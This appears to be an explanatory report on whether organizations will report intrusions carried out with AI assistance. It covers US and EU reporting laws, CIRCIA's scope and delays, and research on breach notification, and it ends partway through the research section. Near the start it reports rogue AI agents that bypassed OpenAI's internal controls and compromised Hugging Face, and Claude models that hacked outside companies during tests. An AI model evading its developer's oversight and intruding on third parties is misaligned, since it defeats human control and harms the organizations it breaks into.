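# Will Organizations Report Intrusions Carried Out with AI Assistance?

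## AI-assisted intrusions and the duties to report them

An AI-assisted intrusion is a break-in to an organization's computer systems in which an AI model did some or all of the work. The model may have written the email that tricked an employee into giving up a password, or it may have run the whole operation without supervision. Governments and AI researchers would like to know how many such intrusions happen each year and whether the number is growing. Nobody can count them directly because most attackers keep their methods secret, so any count depends on what victims notice and what they choose or are required to report.

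The terms "intrusion", "incident" and "data breach" overlap. An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organization's computer systems, whether or not the intruder takes any data. "Incident" is a broader term, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that collects reports of attacks, has proposed a definition that covers any occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is an incident, though nobody got in. A data breach is an exposure of data to people who should not have it, and it doesn't require an intruder. An employee who emails a patient list to the wrong address has caused one. Many of the reporting laws in force apply only to breaches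 of personal data, so they may not cover an intrusion in which someone spends a month inside a company's network but never touches personal data.

### Four grades of AI use

A figure for AI-assisted intrusions means little until one knows how much AI use it takes to qualify. It helps to separate four grades.

The lowest level of AI assistance is help with preparation. For example, a fraudster who speaks no Japanese has a chatbot write a convincing invoice email to an accounts department in Osaka, and does everything else by hand. The second level is AI-written tools, where the model produces code that the attacker runs, such as a program that encrypts a victim's files, rewritten until a particular antivirus product no longer detects it. The third level is an agent that carries out the steps itself under a person's direction. The user names a target, and the agent scans the network, tries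 the passwords it finds and asks for approval before copying anything.

An AI agent can also break into a system without a person choosing the target or ordering the intrusion. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the clearest example, from July 2026. OpenAI said that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic has also reported that some of its Claude models hacked into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. People had started these agents, but no human attacker had planned the intrusions.

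A single intrusion can involve several grades of AI assistance, and it is sensible to record the highest. The count depends heavily on which grades are included, so two agencies could publish correct figures that differ tenfold. If attackers use chatbots as routinely as office workers do, a count that includes preparation will be close to the count of all intrusions and will provide very little information about AI. A count of intrusions run by AI agents would be much smaller and more informative.

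### From an intrusion to a published figure

Six things have to happen before an AI-assisted intrusion shows up in an official statistic:

1. The victim detects the intrusion.
2. The victim, or the incident responder it hires (a firm that investigates an intrusion and removes the attacker), recognises that AI played a part.
3. Someone at the organization, often a lawyer, judges that the incident falls under a reporting duty.
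4. The organization reports it.
5. The report, or the official who processes it, records the AI use.
6. The agency publishes a figure.

Each step passes on only a share of the incidents that reach it, so the losses compound. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 AI-assisted intrusions happen in a year and victims detect 800 of them. They recognise the AI in 30% of those (240), judge half of these reportable (120), report 60% of that half (72), and mention the AI in half of the reports (36). If the agency's publications cover nine in ten of those, the published figure is about 32. None of these shares is outlandish, but together they reduce the published figure to about one-thirtieth of the true number.

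Published figures reliably show the trend only if they miss a constant share of AI-assisted intrusions, and there is no reason to expect that. If investigators go from recognising AI in 30% of the detected cases that involve it to recognising it in 60%, the published figure doubles even if attackers use AI no more than before. The figure could also fall while the danger grew, if agents became harder to tell from human intruders.

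The reporting rate is the share of intrusions that organizations report to an official body. The recognition rate is the share of AI-assisted intrusions that the victim or its investigators identify as AI-assisted. If an organization does not report an intrusion, it is missing from the statistics. If the organization reports it without recognizing that AI was involved, the intrusion is included in the general total but not counted as AI-assisted, so a wave of AI-assisted attacks could appear as an unexplained rise in attacks overall. Errors can also inflate the count of AI-assisted intrusions. For example, a company that lost its customers' data because it forgot to patch a server may find it less embarrassing to blame advanced AI.

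AI safety researchers want these figures because they have few other ways to check their predictions about real attacks. Developers and government institutes test models on hacking exercises and simulated networks, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Forecasters estimate how soon AI will make serious attacks more common. Suppose the tests show that a new model can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, but the count of agent-run intrusions barely moves over the following year. The tests may have overstated the danger, because defences held or attackers preferred their old methods. Or the intrusions may have happened but gone uncounted because they dropped out at one of the six steps. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right without an estimate of how many intrusions drop out.

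### What victims have to report

Reporting laws mostly affect the middle of this sequence, where an organization judges whether it has a duty to report and then decides whether to file. A breach notification law requires an organization to tell affected people, and often a regulator, that personal data was exposed. An incident reporting law requires an organization to tell a government body about a serious cyber incident, usually in confidence, whether or not personal data was exposed. This difference affects any attempt to count intrusions. Breach notices often reach the public, but they aren't required when an intruder leaves personal data untouched. Incident reports cover more kinds of attack but mostly stay in government files.

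All 50 US states have breach notification laws, but their requirements differ, and Merken and Scarcella note that no comprehensive federal equivalent exists. Some federal statutes cover particular industries, such as the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) for health care. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident that is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably want to know about it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will add to these requirements once it takes effect.

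The European Union has three main reporting laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) covers essential services and other important sectors, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the report become public? |
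|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Organizations holding residents' personal data | Exposure of certain types of personal data | Varies; often 30 to 60 days where a state sets a number | Affected people; in many states the attorney general | In some states, which post the notices online |
| SEC rule | US listed companies | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after judging it material | Investors, through an SEC filing | Yes |
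| HIPAA | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | Breach of unsecured health data | 60 days from discovery; yearly to the government for breaches affecting under 500 people | Affected people and the health department | Yes, for breaches affecting 500 or more |
| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | Many critical infrastructure organizations | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for incidents, 24 for payments | CISA | No; only anonymised summaries |
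| EU GDPR | Organizations that control personal data | Personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority; affected people if the risk is high | Not as a rule |
| EU NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organizations in listed sectors | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National response team or authority | Not as a rule |
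| EU DORA | Financial firms | Major technology-related incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, at most 24 after noticing it | Financial supervisor | No |
| UK GDPR | Organizations that control personal data | As under the EU GDPR | 72 hours | Data protection regulator; affected people if the risk is high | Not as a rule |
| Australia, data breaches | Government agencies and most firms with turnover above A$3 million | Breach likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess | Privacy regulator and affected people | No; the regulator publishes totals |
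| Australia, ransom payments | Firms with turnover above A$3 million; critical infrastructure | A ransom payment | 72 hours | Australian Signals Directorate | No |
| Japan, personal data law | Businesses handling personal data | Leak of sensitive data, likely financial harm, suspected malice, or over 1,000 people | First report in 3 to 5 days, full report in 30 or 60 | Privacy regulator and affected people | Not as a rule |

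*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) describes coming rules that will require US government contractors to report breaches of "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, within 72 hours. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches.

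No trigger in the table depends on whether the attacker used AI. The triggers turn on harm: what data got out, how long a service was down, what investors stand to lose. An agent that steals a hospital's records creates the same duty as a teenager who does it by hand. (Developers of the models are in a different position, with no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by a model that has not yet caused concrete harm.)

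CIRCIA required CISA to consider "the sophistication or novelty of the tactics" when it defined a reportable incident, so the agency could have given new techniques special weight. In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA deliberately declined to narrow the definition on that ground, and called the attacker's technique "typically irrelevant" to whether an incident is reportable. It argued that a fixed list of known techniques would prevent it from spotting new ones, which was a main purpose of the law. A victim doesn't need to know the cause, only to reasonably believe that someone acting without lawful authority brought about the harm.

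The duty to report applies whether or not anyone has recognised that AI was involved. For counting AI-assisted intrusions, this is an advantage over a rule that covered only AI attacks, which would depend on victims identifying them. But the reporting trigger doesn't prompt victims to look for AI, and a total of incidents doesn't show how many involved it.

### CIRCIA's terms and scope

Of these laws, CIRCIA would come closest to producing a national count of serious attacks in the United States. The federal government had long relied on voluntary cooperation. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the law responded to concerns that grew after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates to reach its customers. The other was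 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast.

govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires an organization to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack is not a covered incident. The organization must then send updates whenever it learns "substantial new or different information", until the incident is over. The duty to send updates could matter a good deal for AI-assisted intrusions, because three days into an investigation a victim may know little more than that its files are encrypted. If it finds evidence of an AI agent in the logs in week five, that evidence would reach CISA through an update, provided that the organization regards it as substantial new information. The statute also lets an incident responder, an insurer or a law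 firm file on the victim's behalf, and a responder is more likely than most victims to recognize an AI-run intrusion.

The proposed rule covers organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that are too large to count as small businesses. It also covers smaller ones that meet criteria specific to their sector, such as hospitals and certain defence contractors. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) cites an estimate by Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks that the rule covers about 316,000 organizations. About 72,000 of them are defence contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Department of Defense.

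The definition of a reportable incident is much tighter. CISA (2024), in a fact sheet on the proposal, lists four kinds of impact, any one of which is enough:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or network;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations;
- a disruption of the organization's business or its delivery of goods and services;
- unauthorised access that came through a cloud or other outside provider, or through a compromised supplier.

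The impact must actually have happened. An imminent risk of it does not count.

An intrusion by itself is often not reportable. If an AI agent entered a water utility's network through the utility's own unpatched server, mapped what it found, and lost access before doing any damage, the utility would probably have nothing to report, because entry alone counts only if the intruder came through a third party. If the same agent had come in through the utility's cloud provider, the utility would have to report the intrusion. CISA justifies this difference by citing attacks like SolarWinds, which may do little harm to each victim but a lot to the country, and whose spread the government needs to track. That is a good reason to include third-party attacks, but direct intrusions still matter to anyone measuring what AI agents can do.

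The definition also excludes attempts. The fact sheet's examples of incidents unlikely to qualify include blocked phishing emails, failed attempts to gain access, malware that antivirus software quarantines, and the exploitation of a known flaw where defenders catch the intruder quickly. Cheap AI labour would probably first increase the number of attempts, most of them failures, and CIRCIA reports would not show that increase until more attempts succeeded. Still, there is a case for the narrower definition, because CISA would learn little about AI if it received more reports than it could read. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes how several participants at CISA's public meetings in June 2026 warned that even the proposed standard would overwhelm the agency with low-value reports.

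A report must describe the attacker's tactics and techniques "where applicable", alongside the affected systems, the dates and the effect on operations. An organization could include AI use there, although the statute doesn't mention AI. In return, the law offers a safe harbour, a legal promise that what an organization reports will not be used against it. Under govinfo's text of the act, the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no court or regulator may receive them in evidence. Balonis, in Poireault's account, points out that this protection doesn't cover the underlying incident or answers an organization gives under subpoena. A shareholder can still sue over the attack, using other evidence.

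If an organization stays silent, CISA can first request the information and then issue a subpoena. It can then refer the matter to the Justice Department or, for federal contractors, to the officials who can suspend them from government work. CISA can use these powers only if it has some reason to suspect an incident.

CISA would have to brief congressional leaders every month on how many reports it had received, how many of them were voluntary, and what trends it saw in attackers' techniques. Part of each briefing has to be unclassified. *Title 6, Domestic Security* also requires the agency to issue quarterly public reports of "aggregated, anonymized observations". A figure for AI-assisted incidents could appear in either the briefings or the public reports. Outsiders could not check it against the underlying cases because the victims stay anonymous, which is part of why they are willing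 to report.

### Where CIRCIA stands

These duties don't bind anyone yet, because the statute leaves their start date to CISA's final rule, which is late. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, then targets of May and September 2026. SC Media attributes part of the delay to scheduling problems connected with a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. News coverage through early December showed no sign of a change. Fein and colleagues put the usual limit for such a review at 90 days, which would run out at the end of December.

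The text under review is not public, so the scope could still shrink. Industry groups have asked CISA to cover fewer organizations, require less in each report, and accept reports that companies already file elsewhere. The statute allows that last change where another federal agency collects substantially similar information on a similar timetable and has an agreement to share it, but the 2024 proposal named no existing requirement that would qualify. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The law firm Wiley says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that it is unclear how far CISA has changed the proposal. Fein and colleagues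 expect no substantial change to the requirements.

For now, Mascellino notes, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A power company or a hospital may have to report them to a state attorney general, the SEC or its industry's regulator, but reporting to CISA is voluntary.

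## Four views on whether the reports will come

People disagree about how much will change once CIRCIA's reporting requirement takes effect. The law's sponsors expect a legal duty to produce reports, while sceptics expect companies to say as little as they can whatever the law requires. Some security companies would rather collect the information from whoever can see the attacker, and many of the industries that would have to report doubt that more reports are worth the cost.

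Most of these arguments are older than AI-run intrusions. Lawmakers and companies made them in 2021 and 2022, after the SolarWinds attack, when asking whether victims would report intrusions of any kind. The arguments still apply, because a company that keeps an intrusion secret also keeps the AI's part in it secret. A person can hold more than one of these views. Brad Smith of Microsoft, for example, wanted a legal duty to report but also described how little the SolarWinds victims had noticed by themselves.

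### Legal duties will bring the reports in

A company that reports an intrusion spends staff time and legal fees on it and may lose customers. Most of the benefit goes to other organizations, which can block the attacker before it reaches them. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said in a statement that Mascellino quotes, "One organization's detection is another's protection." Laube, in *Cyber Risk Information Sharing with Authorities*, makes the economic argument that defenders who each follow their own interests share less than would be best for society, which can lead regulators to require sharing. In its 2024 proposal, CISA pointed out that even organizations outside the rule would benefit from earlier warnings and from software that vendors had fixed because of someone else's report.

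Congress's main example was the SolarWinds intrusion. In November 2020 the security company FireEye found that intruders had broken into its network. It voluntarily asked Microsoft for help, alerted the federal government and told the public. The investigation led to the malicious SolarWinds update, which had gone to more than 17,000 customers. Microsoft's president told the Senate that without FireEye's openness "we would likely still be unaware of this campaign" (Smith, 2021, *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*). Yvette Clarke, who chaired the House subcommittee working on a reporting bill, thought the country had been lucky that FireEye came forward. At a hearing on the draft, Clarke asked, "Where would we be if they had chosen not to?" (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2021, *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*).

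Senators Mark Warner, Marco Rubio and Susan Collins introduced their own bill that July, with a 24-hour reporting deadline. "We shouldn't be relying on voluntary reporting to protect our critical infrastructure," Warner said in his office's *Leading National Security Senators Introduce Bipartisan Cyber Reporting Bill* (2021). The bill offered companies limited immunity to encourage them to report. Congress eventually passed a version by Gary Peters and Rob Portman, which became CIRCIA. One of its purposes, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Peters and Portman Landmark Provision Requiring Critical Infrastructure to Report Cyber Attacks*, was to let CISA "warn others of the threat".

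Supporters of mandatory reporting disagreed about how to treat companies that don't comply. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, and Chris Inglis, then national cyber director, told a congressional hearing in September 2021 that they favoured fines, according to Insurance Journal (2021). Easterly doubted that subpoenas would get information to CISA quickly enough. Ronald Bushar of FireEye Mandiant, which investigates intrusions, told the House subcommittee that reporting should be mandatory but opposed fines. He argued that an organization that suffers an attack is the victim of a crime, barring gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and that subpoenas are therefore more appropriate. He also wanted the government to send useful information back so that companies would get something in return for reporting. CIRCIA as enacted is closer to Bushar's position than to Easterly's, since it relies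 on subpoenas and legal protection for the reports. If it fails to bring in reports, supporters of fines will be able to argue that Congress should have used the stronger penalty.

European legislators reached a similar conclusion. Bart Groothuis, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on NIS2, had earlier run cybersecurity at the Dutch defence ministry. In The Record's *An interview with Bart Groothuis*, he describes visiting companies to tell them that hackers had stolen their intellectual property, and finding only basic security measures. He began to think legislation was necessary because chief executives were not paying attention, so he put much of his hope in making senior managers responsible. In The Parliament Magazine's *We all need to up our game on cybersecurity*, he calls the subject a "matter for the boss" and welcomes the directive's focus on company boards.

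Groothuis's draft report, however, criticised the Commission's deadline for a first notification and suggested the GDPR's 72 hours instead, according to ENCAVIBS, a research project at the University of Luxembourg. The position the European Parliament adopted kept 24 hours for incidents that interrupt a service, but allowed 72 for those that compromise its confidentiality or integrity. A short deadline helps the next target, but it requires the victim to report when it knows least about what happened.

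### Organizations will say as little as they can

Claroty, a company that protects industrial systems, supported the House bill. It wrote to the House Committee on Homeland Security that executives too often decide against reporting incidents and choose "to quietly fix them behind the scenes". Businesses had long resisted mandatory disclosure because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations, HeraldNet reported from the Senate's SolarWinds hearing. Smith said that even after the SolarWinds attack became front-page news, only a select few of the organizations that were attacked, or that knew something about it, had been willing to share information publicly.

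A large fine for failing to report an intrusion may change little if regulators rarely catch anyone. Casovan mentions in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the kidney dialysis chain DaVita agreed to pay $15 million to settle a class action over a 2025 ransomware attack. Suppose another health company expects to pay that much if its own intrusion becomes public, and sees a one-in-five chance of this happening even if it says nothing. Reporting would cost it $15 million. Silence would cost $3 million on average before any fine, so a fine for silence would have to exceed $60 million to make reporting cheaper. If the chance of discovery were one in two, a fine of just over $15 million would be enough. This calculation leaves out that executives may also report because they think it right or because they fear prosecution.

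Claroty concluded that the penalties should be heavier. It said companies complied only halfheartedly with European privacy law until the GDPR introduced large fines.

Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, give a reason to doubt that this is enough. They model a regulator that audits companies and punishes those that failed to report a breach. An audit can't distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Fining both punishes honest companies with poor monitoring, while sparing any company that pleads ignorance makes concealment safe. They find that it may be difficult to set the penalty at a level where the law benefits society, even on optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses.

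Heavier penalties could even reduce what companies know about intrusions. Lifeboat Foundation's *Cybersecurity reporting mandates could make us more vulnerable, not less*, an opinion piece, argues that if the law punishes companies for knowing about an intrusion and keeping quiet, they can protect themselves by not looking very hard. It also predicts that companies will classify breaches in whatever way fits a loophole. The piece offers predictions rather than evidence, but AI-assisted intrusions make its argument more plausible. Working out whether an AI agent carried out an attack takes extra investigation, which a company that only wants its systems running again can skip without hiding anything.

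Companies can also report on time and say very little. Under CISA's proposed rule, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a report would face criminal penalties. Honest mistakes aren't covered, but a cautious lawyer will still want to remove whatever investigators haven't confirmed, which early on will often include any suspicion that an AI agent was involved. The proposal would also make companies keep logs and communications about a reported incident for two years, as Poireault notes. People suing the company could seek those records, which the safe harbour doesn't protect.

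None of this requires lawyers to recommend breaking the law. Fein and colleagues, who advise companies on breaches at the law firm Covington & Burling, tell clients to rehearse their response, update their notification procedures, list their existing reporting duties and look for places where a CIRCIA report might "implicate other legal risks". A company that follows this advice will probably report to CISA when it has to, but it will have a lawyer review the report first.

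Many breach notification laws have a risk-of-harm threshold, which lets a company stay silent if it judges that harm is unlikely. The company makes that judgment itself, often with incomplete evidence. In *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, an analysis of firms' incentives, the legal scholar Thaw recommends that any such threshold carry a presumption in favour of notification. A company that could not tell whether an intruder had copied its files would then have to notify people, whereas now it might decide not to. Thaw also thinks disclosure rules work best as part of broader security regulation.

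### Victims are the wrong source

Even an honest victim may be unable to tell whether an attacker used an AI agent. The instructions to the model and the model's reasoning stay in the attacker's account with an AI developer or on the attacker's own computer. The victim sees only what reaches its network, such as a login with a stolen password, which a person could also have typed. The AI developer is a better source on AI use. Failing that, the next best sources are an incident responder that has seen dozens of similar cases or a company that scans the internet for attackers' servers.

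The SolarWinds investigation gives this view some support, though no AI was involved. Smith testified that Microsoft had told 60 customers that the attackers had compromised them, and that it had noticed each compromise before the customer did. Microsoft could do this because it saw traffic between many customers' networks and its own cloud services. Requiring those customers to report an intrusion within three days of discovering it would not have helped, because they had not discovered the intrusions.

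Incident responders have a similar advantage. At the time of the House hearing, Bushar's company was working on more than 150 active intrusions, and it had handled tens of thousands over 17 years. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, wanted companies like his to be able to report threat intelligence (information about attackers' methods and the systems they use) confidentially to a central agency. In Cheddar's *SolarWinds Hearing Weighs Public Private Response to Cyber Threats*, Mandia says this intelligence would reach the people who can act on it much faster than incident disclosure, which "just takes too long". An incident responder could also compare the traces of a suspected AI agent across several victims, which a hospital with only one intrusion to study could not do.

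Some network operators can count attacks without asking any victim. In October 2026, after AI agents had found previously unknown flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave figures for attempted attacks on its network, which carries traffic for many websites. Casovan reports that he put them at thousands in the ten hours before the flaws were announced, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after, and millions soon afterwards. CIRCIA reports would not include the failed attempts. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the internet-scanning company Censys found far more activity from ARTEX, an offensive AI tool, than the reported campaigns accounted for.

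But outside observers can't see everything either. Prince's figures count attempts but don't show how many succeeded or how many came from an AI agent. Smith warned senators that studying only the victims Microsoft had found would create a selection bias, because Microsoft could not see attacks that stayed on a customer's own servers or moved to another company's cloud. The White House at the time estimated the victims at about 100 private companies and nine federal agencies. Microsoft had found 60 customers, some of them outside the United States, so it had missed at least 49 or so of the American victims. Similarly, when attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, the models' developers can't see what they do.

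CIRCIA doesn't require a cloud company or AI developer to report an intrusion it notices at another organization, because the duty falls on the organization that suffers the incident. CISA notes that CIRCIA also leaves in place the Stored Communications Act's limits on what providers of communication and remote computing services may disclose. Making AI developers the main source of figures would therefore require either a different law or a good deal of voluntary cooperation. In late October 2026, according to Casovan, US lawmakers were pressing leading AI companies for information on security risks.

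### More reports are not worth their cost

The organizations that would have to report have pressed this objection since Congress was drafting CIRCIA. In 2021, two electric utility associations, the American Public Power Association and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, wrote that new mandates would take resources "away from securing and defending systems" without making the country much safer. They noted that utilities already had to report certain incidents to the Department of Energy and the bodies that oversee the grid, and complained that the bills treated a utility with 250 customers like one with millions. NTCA, which represents rural broadband companies, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that its members average 30 employees, of whom perhaps one or two work on security, often alongside another job. After an intrusion, those same employees would have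 to remove the intruder and write the report.

DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a trade association for the technology industry, objected to the 24-hour notifications in NIS2 because it wanted companies to spend the crucial early phase of an incident limiting the damage.

CISA's 2024 proposal answered some of these complaints by exempting many small organizations, but it didn't satisfy Peters, one of the senators who had written the law. In a July letter from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2024), Peters called the proposal overbroad and said it would make companies report temporary disruptions, when Congress had meant significant ones. Peters also worried that compliance would pull security staff away from their work, and that CISA wouldn't be able to sort and analyse everything it received.

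Peters's letter says that CISA expected 200,000 reports a year, but this seems to be a misreading. The CISA proposal estimates 210,525 reports over the eleven years from 2023 to 2033. That averages about 19,000 a year, or one for every 16 or 17 organizations covered, though the number would be higher in the years when the duty applied. Peters also suspected that the true number would exceed CISA's estimate. That concern still applies, because the estimate depends on how companies read a vague definition. CISA put the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would bear $1.4 billion. Industry's largest cost is learning what the rule requires, followed by preserving records, so organizations would have to pay something even if they were never attacked.

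Companies repeated many of these complaints in 2026. Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) says commenters feared a flood of low-impact reports and objected to how much sensitive information victims would have to disclose. At CISA's meetings in June, according to Fein and colleagues, many participants wanted to drop the test that covers companies based on size alone. Under the proposal, an incident at a covered company can be reportable even if the affected systems have nothing to do with critical infrastructure, so a large food company might have to report an attack that disabled only its marketing department.

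Some participants also worried about security at CISA. A collection of reports on victims' networks and their unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker. Groothuis supported NIS2, but he had a similar worry about another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, under which software makers would report vulnerabilities to the EU's cybersecurity agency. He described those reports to The Record as "a treasure."

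CISA responded in the proposal that it worried less about receiving too many reports than too few. It needs enough reports to distinguish a coordinated campaign from unrelated incidents, and it thought modern data tools would help it handle a large volume. It also denied wanting as many reports as the law would allow. At the June meetings, its officials repeatedly asked critics to propose specific wording but did not commit to narrowing the rule.

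A separate objection concerns labelling intrusions as AI-assisted. Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that "AI doesn't change the fundamentals of security." Casovan advises organizations to install updates quickly, know what software they are running, use multifactor authentication and have a plan. If an intruder gets in with a stolen password, the victim has to change the password whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. Casovan doesn't argue against reporting, and says that AI makes neglecting these basics far more damaging. But if the defences are the same, a victim gains little by finding out whether AI was involved. Properly answering a question about AI on a reporting form could take an investigator days, even though adding the question takes almost no effort.

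The objection is strongest if reports exist only to help victims and likely targets defend themselves. An AI label would mostly help others, such as forecasters and officials who judge how fast the danger from AI is growing. Victims would then bear the burden of providing information that someone else uses, the same problem that led CIRCIA's supporters to ask for a legal duty to report.

### The facts in dispute

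People could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much work a victim should do for the benefit of others. But much of the dispute depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

1. **Do notification laws increase disclosure?** Supporters of CIRCIA need the answer to be yes. If disclosure rises only when penalties are heavy, Easterly was right to want fines.
2. **What do listed companies tell investors when they have to disclose an attack?** They could meet their deadlines with filings that leave out how the attacker got in, which would favour those who expect vagueness.
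3. **How do organizations conceal intrusions, and how do they get caught?** The chance of discovery largely determines whether silence pays.
4. **How many intrusions go unreported?** For tracking a trend, it matters less how low the reporting rate is than whether it stays steady.
5. **Can a victim tell that an attacker used AI?** If victims and their investigators usually can't, a perfectly obeyed reporting law would still produce a poor count of AI-assisted intrusions.
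6. **How much do AI developers see, and how much of it do they report?** The case for relying on them weakens as attackers move to open-weight models.
7. **Could a reporting system produce reliable figures at a reasonable cost?** Industry's objections are mainly to a broad duty with long forms, and they would have less force against detailed questions put to a small sample of victims.

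## Do notification laws increase disclosure?

Notification laws almost certainly increase disclosure where reporting used to be voluntary. When Australia and Britain required organizations to report breaches to a regulator in 2018, the number of reports multiplied within a year. The American state laws are older and researchers have studied them more closely, but most of those studies are about whether the laws reduced breaches or identity theft. Hardly any measure disclosure separately, and some that seem to disagree are based on counts of different things.

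### Fifty states, fifteen years

California's breach notification law took effect in 2003. The other 49 states followed, ending with Alabama and South Dakota in 2018. For most of that time some states had a law and others didn't, so researchers can compare the two groups in something close to an experiment.

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose organizations in one state disclose 40 breaches the year before a law and 60 the year after, while in a state without a law the number goes from 40 to 50. Attacks were presumably increasing everywhere, so the researcher subtracts the second state's rise of 10 from the first state's rise of 20 and attributes the remaining 10 to the law. With 50 states and many years, researchers use a regression that gives each state its own baseline, so that California's size doesn't distort the result, and each year its own baseline, to remove national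 trends.

This comparison works only if the two groups of states would have followed similar trends without the law. If states passed laws because identity theft there was already rising, the comparison would be misleading. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) is the best-known use of the method. A pre-publication version reports that states with more identity theft were no quicker to adopt a law. It also quotes Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's law, attributing its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, think adoption was less random than that, since laws tended to come earlier in states with strong consumer protection. But they too find little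 sign that the groups' trends were diverging beforehand.

A harder problem is that the laws apply based on where the customer lives, not where the company is located. From 2003, a retailer in Oregon had to notify its California customers of a breach, whatever Oregon's own law required. Some companies in states without a law were therefore already disclosing breaches, so comparing states with and without laws understates the laws' effect. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) argues that this matters less than it seems, because about 92% of the breaches in its data hit small, medium-sized or local organizations, which have fewer customers in other states.

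### Why a count of breaches misleads

The number of breaches researchers can count is the number that happened multiplied by the share that organizations disclosed. Lawmakers hope notification laws will increase that share and also reduce the number of breaches, because a company that must disclose its breaches has a reason to prevent them.

Suppose 100 breaches happen in a state in a year and organizations disclose 30% of them, so the public count is 30. The state then passes a notification law. Organizations improve their security and only 80 breaches happen the next year, but they now disclose 50% of them, so the count rises to 40. Anyone who looked only at the count would think the law had led to more breaches, although breaches had fallen by a fifth. If organizations had disclosed 40% of breaches before the law, the count would have been 40 in both years and the law would seem to have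 had no effect.

More careful statistics can't fix this, because the count depends on two unknowns, the number of breaches and the share that companies disclose. Romanosky and colleagues noticed early that once a law forces companies to disclose, "their breaches enter the statistics", which creates the impression that breaches are rising. They concluded that analysing the number of breaches directly was unlikely to be useful, and studied identity theft instead.

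The number of breaches researchers can see also depends on who publishes the notices. Several of the studies use a database from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California non-profit that has collected reports of breaches since 2005 from government agencies, the news media and other sources. According to Vaaler and Greenwood, 14 states began publishing information about breaches between 2005 and 2019, sometimes long after passing their laws. California started in 2012. When a state starts publishing, the Clearinghouse can pick up breaches it would otherwise have missed, even if companies there haven't changed their behavior.

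The state archives are also patchy. In 2021 Volkswagen's and Audi's American businesses discovered a breach affecting more than three million people. Vaaler and Greenwood searched the 19 public archives that existed by then and found no entry for it in at least seven. Indiana's entry was a single line with a date and two totals.

### Did breaches fall?

Vaaler and Greenwood counted publicised breaches in each state and the District of Columbia for every year from 2005 to 2019, which gave them 765 observations. After a state passed a notification law, its count fell by about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. They split the data by cause (outside hackers or employees' mistakes), left out the largest listed companies, left out breaches recorded from state attorneys general, and still found no effect. They describe the results as precisely estimated nulls, meaning the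 true effect must be close to zero.

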